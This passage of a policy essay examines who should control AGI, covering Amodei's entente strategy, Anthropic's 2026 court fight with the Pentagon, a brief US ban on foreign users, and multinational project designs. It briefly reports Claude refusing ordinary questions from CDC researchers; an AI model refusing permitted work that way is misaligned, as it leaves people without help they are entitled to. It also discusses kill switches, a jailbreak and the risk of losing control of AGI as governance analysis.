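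Even a perfectly healthy American democracy answers only to Americans. Aschenbrenner's two international proposals go some way towards meeting this complaint.

Aschenbrenner has in mind something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943 for the allies. In that agreement, Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' atomic work and promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without both countries' consent. A similar arrangement would give allied governments a real veto. But the countries he names and the rest of NATO contain only about one in seven of the world's people, and India, the largest democracy, isn't on his list. The precedent is also discouraging. Congress, which had not been told about the agreement, passed a law in 1946 that cut the British off from most atomic information, and in 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent. An ally whose data centres were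 all in America could lose its veto just as easily.

Aschenbrenner would offer other countries a deal modelled on Atoms for Peace and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The democracies would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to attack with it. In return, the other countries would give up their own projects and accept safety rules. He includes dictatorships in the offer, so their citizens would not lose the benefits because of their government. But the deal would not give those citizens a say in the rules. They would live under what he calls a "US-led umbrella" and could do very little if the United States went back on the deal.

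How good this arrangement is for someone in Jakarta depends mostly on what would happen otherwise. In Katzke and Futerman's example, holding back left an 80% chance that nobody would build superintelligence. Suppose she thinks lasting Chinese rule would be 0.6 as bad as extinction. If extinction counts as 1, her expected harm from holding back is 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.54), or about 0.13. Her expected harm from an American project is 0.1, plus 90% of whatever harm American dominance would do her. She should therefore welcome the project only if she thinks American dominance would be less than about 0.03 as bad as extinction, which is a twentieth of the harm she expects from Chinese rule.

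If she thinks China is 80% likely to build superintelligence if America holds back, the limit rises to about 0.46. She could then be glad of even a fairly overbearing American project. So she doesn't need to admire the United States to be persuaded by Aschenbrenner, but she does need to believe that the race is nearly unavoidable, and most of the people best placed to judge that are taking part in it.

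## Anthropic between the democratic alliance and the Pentagon

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts the democracies-first reply and has based much of his company's policy on it. In 2026 the US government nevertheless blacklisted Anthropic after he refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose it chose. A few months later, the government ordered the company to shut out all foreigners.

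### The entente strategy

Amodei set out his strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 that mostly describes how AI might cure diseases and reduce poverty. He called it an entente, an old diplomatic word for an understanding between friendly states. It has four stages:

1. A coalition of democracies builds AI quickly, protects its supply of advanced chips, and keeps chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries.
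2. The coalition gains a clear lead, if only for a while.
3. It turns this lead into military superiority, and offers to share AI's benefits with countries that support its efforts to promote democracy.
4. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they do better by taking the offer than by competing.

Amodei's plan resembles Aschenbrenner's, and both take Atoms for Peace as a model. But Amodei also wanted other countries to support democracy, which Aschenbrenner did not ask of them. People living under a dictator might welcome this pressure on him, but they might also go without a new cancer drug if he refused the terms.

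The physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" whatever one's ethics or politics, because he expects whoever wins a race to AGI to lose control of it. A writer in Current Affairs argues that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, then hands a terrible power to a military whose commander has just invaded a sovereign country. Tegmark's objection would apply however well the democracies behaved, while the second depends on the conduct of the leading democracy, a concern that Amodei's later essays gradually came to acknowledge.

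In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, Amodei defended export controls on chips as a way to keep the most powerful AI in the hands of the United States and its allies. That April he suggested that democracies could use part of their lead to learn how models work inside before building much stronger ones, which is close to Aschenbrenner's point about time for safety. His position changed more in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a 38-page sequel to the first essay. Amodei now treated democracies as a possible source of tyranny as well as a defence against it. He called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and thought they should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. By September he was also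 asking the whole industry to slow down.

So Amodei had attached a condition to arming democracies. When he published it, he was already arguing with the Pentagon about what it meant.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic set fewer restrictions for military customers than for commercial ones. Military customers could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but their terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

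That autumn the department wanted Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to allow it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said he had many other suppliers, and that they would never hold a veto over his department.

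Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he might declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy could use for spying or sabotage, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable. The second threat also went well beyond Karp and Zamiska, who say only that engineers ought to serve.

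Amodei (2026) answered publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, giving a different reason for each refusal. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". The government can already buy scattered records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. Because the law had not caught up with these capabilities, a promise to stay within it offered little protection.

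His objection to fully autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought such weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human, might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's AI was too unreliable for them. He had offered to help the department make it more reliable.

Unlike Rotblat, who had asked to leave the atomic bomb project, Amodei asked to keep working with the government on his own terms. His statement opened by affirming "the existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". After the government broke with Anthropic, he told CBS News that "we have to defend our country from autocratic adversaries like China and like Russia" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

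### Who decides in a democracy

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted that Anthropic was trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", and he ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the destiny of the armed forces.

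Despite the insults, the Pentagon's side has a serious argument. Amodei, unlike the president, was not elected, so if he can rule out lawful uses of a system that soldiers rely on, he is making military policy without answering to voters. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception. Such a call could delay the response to a missile attack. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the case more calmly for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

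Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions and may choose its contractors. He claimed only a seller's right to set terms. Refusing to sell something is different from forbidding it, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic also couldn't have enforced its terms by technical means, because it could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the military had it.

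This defence weakens as the number of suppliers falls. Suppose each capable company has an independent 30% chance of refusing a particular use. With four companies, the chance that all refuse is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%, so no single company has much of a veto. With only one company, the chance is 30%, and its executives can decide what the government may do. (Refusals may not be independent, since researchers at different laboratories often share opinions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that OpenAI and Google employees filed in Anthropic's support.) Torenberg's analogy of a private company with the only atomic bomb was therefore a poor fit for February 2026, when Hegseth boasted of his other vendors, but it could fit the first company to build AGI.

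Even then, that would not necessarily mean the president should decide alone. Americans also elect Congress, which could pass laws governing the military's use of AI. Amodei noted that members of both parties opposed warrantless purchases of Americans' data. But Congress had not turned that opposition into law, so Hegseth could fairly answer that he was following the law as it stood.

### The blacklist and the court rulings

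Hegseth's post also barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued on 9 March in both California and Washington. Later that month, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco paused the wider ban. She wrote that if the department was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". On 8 April, however, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation challenged there, because the country was at war with Iran and the judges did not want to manage how the military obtained AI.

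Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and its case rested mainly on a lack of trust. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation two to one.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
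| **Who must pose the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Need for hostile intent** | Yes | No |
| **Why the government acted** | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Result** | Permanent injunction against the wider ban | The department may keep Claude out of its contracts |

The two courts applied different statutes, so their rulings conflict only about the government's motive. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might cause deaths by refusing to cooperate during an operation. It relied partly on an episode in which Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic fixed the problem. Judge Karen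 LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law required malicious intent too.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worries about where such reasoning leads. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it asks whether a logistics contractor that will not send its staff into a war zone without enough protection is now a supply chain risk as well.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

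The designation remains in force. In a television interview on 20 November, Michael said that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk because its terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The prohibitions he described are much broader than the two restrictions in the California record.

Anthropic says the exclusion that followed its refusal has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. A small firm with one big military customer would have had far less freedom to refuse.

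### What the refusal tests

The democracies-first reply gives no reason to make a democracy less free, so Amodei could refuse to assist mass domestic surveillance and still support the democratic alliance. But somebody has to judge whether a given request would make a democracy less free.

Neither the government nor its supplier is a good judge of whether a government request endangers democracy. A government that decides alone can ask for anything. But if every supplier decides for itself, the state can't plan a war, and executives with shares to sell will sometimes claim principles that serve their financial interests. The obvious solution is an outside judge, but there may not be enough time for one when the first AGI is developed. In this dispute, two courts took about six months to reach opposite conclusions about why the government had acted.

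Amodei could refuse only because his company was private. In the national AGI project that Aschenbrenner expects, nobody would have a contract to decline. An individual researcher could still resign, as Rotblat did, but the project would keep the models.

A national project would also need machines that refuse illegal orders, and the Washington ruling makes those harder to justify. The appeals court accepted that a model's tendency to refuse could be a security risk. It was considering lawful operations, so its reasoning might not apply to a machine that refused only unlawful orders. But no commander could be certain beforehand that a machine would correctly tell lawful orders from unlawful ones, and the same uncertainty was enough for the majority to uphold the ban. Anyone who relies on such machines to protect democracy should want Congress to specify in advance which orders the machines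 may refuse.

### Whom the red lines protect

The cosmopolitan objects that Anthropic's surveillance rule protects too small a group. Its usage policy prohibited mass surveillance "of Americans". In his statement, Amodei wrote of "mass domestic surveillance", and in the next sentence he supported AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". He did not say whether such a mission could include watching an entire foreign population. American law gives little protection to the people Anthropic's rule leaves out, because the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches generally doesn't extend to foreigners abroad.

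Goodin's examples of fumes and rivers suggest the opposite, that a harm Washington may not impose on Americans is even harder to justify imposing on Canadians. But he drew them from international law, which has never clearly banned spying on foreigners. Nearly every state does it, including those that object when others do.

Amodei's best defence is that domestic surveillance is especially dangerous. A government that watches all its citizens can find every opponent and arrest them before they organise, but it cannot normally arrest someone in Jakarta. If Anthropic's rule against domestic surveillance preserves American democracy, and the democracies-first reply is right, the person in Jakarta benefits too.

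This is a good reason to put domestic surveillance first, but a weaker one for leaving everything else out. Washington can't arrest the woman in Jakarta, but it could pass what it learns about her to a government that can. If the United States gained the decisive lead that the entente strategy aims for, its own power over her might also grow.

Amodei has suggested a wider rule. In his January essay he argued that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity, and such a crime does not depend on the victims' nationality. Anthropic could refuse to help watch any whole population, foreign or American, and still help the US government spy on a particular general or terrorist. The Pentagon would presumably have objected to that rule even more. Amodei may have chosen the restriction Americans were most likely to defend, which would be sensible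 in a negotiation but doesn't answer the cosmopolitan objection.

The restriction on autonomous weapons does more for foreigners, although Amodei presented it in national terms too, saying he would not supply a product that "puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". Most of the people an unreliable weapon might kill by mistake live in the countries where America fights, so his refusal protects them whether or not he had them in mind. But this protection is temporary, because his statement gives no reason to withhold autonomous weapons from an unjust war once they are reliable and properly supervised.

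### The eighteen-day ban on foreign users

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It said this was necessary to ensure compliance, presumably because it couldn't check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users overnight. Its older models stayed available.

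The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, had issued the order on national security grounds. Export law can apply inside the United States because it treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export" to her country. The ordinary rule exempts permanent residents, but Anthropic mentioned no exemption when it described this order. A researcher from India who had helped train Fable 5 could therefore have lost the right to use it.

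The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The company said the technique had found only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that rival models could find them without a jailbreak. This is Anthropic's account, and officials may have known more. But if a jailbreak was the whole problem, nationality was a strange criterion, because an American criminal could use the same technique.

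The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models, "including deemed export", as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic announced it would begin restoring access the next day, in a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces.

### A promise that one government can suspend

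Anthropic's stated purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity. Nobody can blame it for failing to serve foreigners while the law prohibited it from doing so, just as nobody blames a doctor when soldiers keep her from her patients. Moving its computers abroad would hardly have helped, since American export controls also cover technology re-exported from a third country. An American company can keep a promise to benefit humanity only as long as the US government allows it.

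A brief suspension can serve everyone. If Fable 5 had really made it easy to attack hospitals, foreigners too would have been safer without it, and a trustee for humanity would have wanted it switched off. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law. Its published objections concerned the evidence and the procedure, and it did not argue that foreign users had the same claim to the model as American ones.

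That argument would have been awkward for Anthropic to make, because the company had already cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue, and it supports export controls on chips. The entente strategy depends on denying technology to some countries for the eventual good of all. A company that accepts such exclusions has to say which ones benefit humanity, but the government did not consult Anthropic on that question in June.

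The ban also undermined that strategy's central offer, which is to share the benefits with other countries if they support the coalition and with adversaries if they stop competing with it. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet the order as Anthropic described it made no exception for the British. Given that precedent, Japan or India would be unwise to give up a national model in exchange for access that the US government could quickly withdraw.

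Americans lost the models too, which gave voters and large companies a reason to complain, but that may not happen again. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. With such controls, a company could obey the next order by shutting out only foreigners, who have no vote.

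## Proposals for an AGI project owned by many nations

A researcher who accepts the cosmopolitan objection may reasonably ask whom she could build AGI for instead of one nation. A company that has promised to benefit humanity is a doubtful choice, because one government can make it shut out its foreign users. She could instead work for an AGI project that several nations own and govern together. The Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed international control of atomic energy, and several writers have drawn up plans for AI since 2023.

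Sharing ownership matters most if AGI would give its builders power over everyone else. Forethought, a research group that studies how society could manage the arrival of advanced AI, argues in *AGI and World Government* that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government if AI improved fast enough. The group tentatively concludes that several democratic governments should lead the project.

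### How Intelsat shared control of satellites

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar find a precedent in Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to build the network with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Members invested in the network and paid for what they used. In return they got the service, a share of the profits and free access to inventions from the project.

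The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone. It chose partners mainly because it wanted to win over poorer countries during the Cold War, and imposing a network on them would have been bad propaganda.

Votes depended on how much each member expected to use the system, judged by its international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls counted too, so calls to Hawaii and Guam increased the American share. Forethought gives that share as 60.1% at the start. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room, but the American share could never fall below 50.5%. (These figures don't quite fit together, since 83% of 60.1 is 49.9. A floor of 50.5% needs a starting share of nearly 61%.)

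The Americans had a permanent majority and could carry ordinary votes alone, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, fell to 8.5%, which the three non-European allies could supply. The Europeans could delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

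New Intelsat agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, so the United States could no longer win even an ordinary vote without other members' support. They also added an assembly in which each country had one vote. COMSAT gave up managing the network by 1979.

The United States had promised in 1964 to renegotiate Intelsat's terms later, in order to get a quick deal on favourable terms, and everyone expected its technological lead to shrink in the meantime. That expectation is the hardest part of the precedent to apply to AGI. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader's bargaining position could improve every month, and by the date set for new talks, other countries might be unable to make it give anything up. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that a country whose dominance was growing might be less willing to trade away its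 later influence.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the precedent into a detailed plan, which the group describes as unfinished. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is also essential to chipmaking, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later as an ordinary member.

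| Who holds the equity | Share | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Not spelled out |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% | Countries only |

The United States could again win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. If every share counts, the United States would need almost 15 more percentage points, nearly all that its eight partners hold.

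But companies get no votes for their shares, and Forethought does not explain whether those shares count towards the total. If they don't, and companies buy 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, America would hold 52 of the remaining 78, or two-thirds of the vote. The need for the founders' agreement would then be the only restraint on Washington in major decisions, and Forethought left that condition out of the draft treaty accompanying the plan.

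The plan relies on hardware as well as votes. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to a kill switch. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has AGI. They would protect a stored model much better than one in use, because a model normally has to be decrypted to run.

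A country outside the project would be in good standing if it agreed not to train frontier models, meaning the most capable ones of their time. It would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and part of the 10% of equity. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population.

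Indonesia has about 3.5% of the world's people but would receive about 0.2% of the equity if some 195 countries qualified. An American would have a stake more than 200 times as large as an Indonesian's, although the United States would have to pay for its shares and Indonesia would not. Indonesia's small share could still be worth having. If the project paid out $100 trillion a year, somewhat less than the world now produces, Indonesia would receive $200 billion, or about $700 a person.

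A country that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade. By Forethought's definition, AGI can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, so once AGI exists, an embargo on everything that AI helps to make would cover most of the economy. A government that signed to avoid such an embargo would hardly have consented freely.

Forethought also copies the promise to renegotiate later. The permanent arrangements would come no later than five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner. Five years is a long wait if, as Aschenbrenner believes, a lead of one to three years could decide a war.

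### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the more drastic step of allowing only one laboratory in the world to develop advanced AI. A treaty would ban everyone else from training a model using more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. (Forethought's draft treaty, less than three years later, sets its limit a thousand times higher.) Ordinary AI for tasks such as reading medical scans would continue as before.

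The United States and China might launch the project with a few supporters, but every country could join. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site such as Singapore, which has good relations with both countries. The laboratory would first try to make models that are provably safe at existing levels of ability, and stop if it could not. It would share medical and scientific discoveries, and later the profits from general-purpose AI, fairly among the member states. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips.

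The proposal contains no voting rule, a serious gap for anyone who cares about foreigners having a say. Its security measures could also work against the people the laboratory is supposed to serve. Staff would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for revealing secrets. Rotblat had to leave Los Alamos without telling his colleagues why, and a scientist who thought the world's only AGI laboratory had become dangerous could have to do the same.

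TIME published a version of this plan describing what a "CERN for AI" might look like. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives each member state one vote in its governing council and publishes its results. The name therefore suggests equality and openness, but people use it for very different plans. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that a CERN for AI could belong to Western allies alone or to the whole world. Either version would give its models to anyone who wanted them if it published everything, as physicists do.

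Bostrom thinks an AGI project owned by many nations would be fairer than a national one and more acceptable to other great powers. But setting one up would not by itself stop other projects. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aimed at AGI in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A joint project would have a monopoly only if governments also agreed to close down its rivals, as MAGIC's designers recognised.

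### Shares for anyone who can afford them

Bostrom prefers to start with existing companies. Under what he calls open global investment, one or more AGI companies would sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including America's rivals. The host government, probably the American one, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Foreign investors would share in the profits, and their governments would have less reason to race against a company they partly owned.

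In one version, anybody could buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares would carry ten votes and Class C shares a thousand, and only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy them. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and would like both profits and votes to be widely spread. With these numbers, though, an ordinary shareholder might control very little. If Class C made up 1% of the shares and Class A the rest, Class C holders would have about 91% of the votes, or 1,000 for every 99 held by everyone else.

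Bostrom argues that this would be more equal than nationalising AGI. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of humanity, owned a project in equal parts and foreigners owned nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for ownership of the world's shares at 0.90 to 0.92. Taxes on the profits would spread the money further.

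This is a fair point against people who defend nationalisation as the democratic choice, but it is a weak argument for selling shares because both numbers are close to the maximum. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, so a farmer in Malawi would have practically no influence on a technology that could kill her. Bostrom replies that she would have even less under most realistic alternatives, and that charities or her government could buy shares for her.

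He suggests reassuring foreign investors by placing some data centres abroad and giving other countries cryptographic keys. For example, nine countries might each send a regular signal, with the data centres running only while at least four signals arrive. The data centres would keep running if five countries withheld their signals, but would stop if a sixth did too.

Such devices guard against seizure, but they would not have prevented the American order of June 2026, which barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models and left the company's property alone. Bostrom accepts that the host government could still restrict sales on security grounds, so an investor in Jakarta might own part of a system she was not allowed to use.

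### Who has a say, who benefits and who bears the risk

The cosmopolitan objection suggests three tests for these designs.

| | Who has a say | Who benefits | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelsat for AGI** | The US on most things, with eight allies on major ones | Mostly investors, with 10% for countries in good standing | Everyone, though the founders can switch off data centres |
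| **Exclusive laboratory** | Member states, by rules not yet written | All member states | Everyone, though work stops if models are not provably safe |
| **Open global investment** | Shareholders and the host government | Shareholders, and taxpayers where profits are taxed | Everyone, under the host's safety rules |

None of these designs does well on the first test. The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal have about 9% of the world's people, and Forethought admits that this choice is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It defends the choice as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

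The designs differ more over benefits. In the earlier example of an AGI release, everyone risked a loss L, and someone who counted everyone equally needed the benefit b to exceed 0.25L if only Americans received it. If only the people of the nine founding countries benefit, that threshold falls to about 0.11L. If the United States instead acts alone but gives foreigners a tenth of what its own citizens get, the threshold is lower still, at about 0.074L. By this measure, a national project that shared a little with everyone would do better than a joint project whose members kept all the benefits.

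Some of the benefits are also easy to share. Hausenloy and colleagues note that a scientific result costs little or nothing to pass on once somebody has it, so it fits Miller's duty to give others what one can give at almost no loss. A guaranteed share of profits is worth more to outsiders than a promise of access, because a government can switch off access overnight. Both still depend on the members keeping their word after they become far more powerful than everyone else. A payment of $700 a year also would not make up for living under a foreign government that nobody could remove.

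These plans lie between the two camps. Forethought says its project aims to develop advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity", but also tells Americans that it would let their country "entrench its dominance in AI". Aschenbrenner's allied pact similarly leaves America in the lead. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, recommends a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies, and leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase. Someone who believes that democracies must reach AGI first could work on either of these projects with a clear conscience. A cosmopolitan would prefer them to a national project, since several governments can restrain the leader, but would still see a small minority deciding for everyone.

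### Slowness, leaks and seizure

International bodies are slow to set up. Even Intelsat, the encouraging example, took two years to get from the American law to the interim agreements, and eight years to get from President Kennedy's first public commitment to global coverage. Governments that waited for signs of AGI before starting talks might not have two years. Forethought has also considered a convention in which the United States would pause frontier development for one month while countries drafted treaties, but drafting them in a month would be extraordinarily fast.

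Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) answers the worry about bureaucracy by limiting other countries' influence to a few decisions and "letting the US call the shots day to day". That would probably work, but it makes the project faster by giving foreigners less of a say. The designers of MAGIC can give the better answer that slowness is no disadvantage in a laboratory with no competitors, though this depends on the ban holding.

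Many readers worry more about leaks. One commenter on a forum copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could be enough to reject the idea. If each of nine countries has an independent 5% chance a year of leaking the model, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%, compared with 5% for a project in one country.

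If the encrypted model is divided among the nine founders so that a thief needs the parts held by six of them, the chance of enough leaks in one year falls to about one in a million. But this protects only the stored model. Staff could still leak the methods for building it from memory, as Hall and Fuchs did with the secrets of the atomic bomb. Forethought accepts that more participants could make security harder, but thinks a government project might be more secure than private companies are now.

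A monopoly also creates a single target, since whoever seized the world's only AGI project would have no rival to resist them. Several competing companies can at least check one another. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants addressed a similar worry by proposing to spread atomic plants across several countries, and Forethought proposes the same for data centres. MAGIC would be more exposed at a single site in Singapore, which could not defend it against a great power. Concentration of power is one of Forethought's main reasons for hesitating about a monopoly, since well-regulated private companies might avoid that concentration.

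### Whether to include dictatorships

Forethought wants democracies to govern the project partly because few democratic leaders hope to become dictators, and it is much less likely that most leaders in a group do than that any one leader does. If each of nine leaders had an independent 10% chance of being a would-be dictator, the chance that at least five of them were would be less than one in a thousand. If one country ran the project, the chance that its leader was a would-be dictator would be 10%.

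That is a strong reason to share control, but it applies only where control is shared. Forethought's plan gives one government a majority on day-to-day matters, so the risk there returns to 10%. Democracies may also fail at the same time, as several in Europe did between the world wars, which would make the true risk with nine leaders higher.

Excluding China creates a different danger, since China could respond by racing to build AGI itself or by attacking the project. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it expects the US government to refuse to include it. China could join later and buy shares, but even if it bought all 23% of the shares available, it could not block a major decision alone, because that takes more than a third of the votes. A Chinese official might well conclude that the United States controlled the project and that the other countries were only investors.

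MAGIC treats China as a possible sponsor, which gives it a better chance of stopping the race but would also let a dictatorship help decide what the most powerful AI in the world was for. A cosmopolitan has no easy answer to this, because excluding China would leave well over a billion people unrepresented, yet the government that would represent them is one they never chose. She might reasonably give such governments a veto over dangerous steps but no power to direct the AI.

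### Why the leader would join

The most practical objection is that the leading country has little reason to share. If the United States would keep everything by going alone but only 52% in a joint project, and it cares only about how much it gets, the joint project is worthwhile only if it makes success nearly twice as likely (1/0.52 ≈ 1.9).

The case for sharing is stronger if there is more than enough for everyone. Bostrom observes that owning ten solar systems would satisfy most personal wants, as would owning 1,000 galaxies. A government that thought this way would value half of AGI's wealth nearly as much as all of it, so even a small improvement in safety would justify sharing. But Bostrom adds that many people care about having more than others do, and a government that wants military superiority over its rivals is a clear example.

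Forethought therefore looks for reasons that would persuade a government that still wants to win. Partners would share the cost, at a time when the largest training run might cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. They could also threaten to start their own project, an "Airbus for AGI", and the Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines made by the Dutch company ASML, which every advanced chip factory needs. MacAskill and Hadshar think America's partners have more bargaining power than they had in 1964, when the Europeans considered building a rival satellite system and realised that they couldn't. That power will weaken once the United States has enough chips or can make them at home, so the allies would need to act together and soon.

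Researchers also have some bargaining power. Forethought lists access to talent among the benefits of a multinational project to the US, because foreign scientists may be nervous about helping one country dominate the others, and some of the best American scientists may not want to work on a purely national project. A researcher who refuses to join a national project but offers to join a multinational one gives her government a small reason to choose the multinational project, and a few hundred doing so together would give it a large reason, at least until AI could do their work.

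### The view that nobody should build it

Some people think it is far too early to ask who should own AGI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the institute, proposes that governments stop making AI more capable in dangerous ways until development can go ahead without such risks. People could keep using today's safe applications. On this view, losing control of the system would be just as deadly in a joint project as in a national one, even if the joint project had a perfectly fair voting rule.

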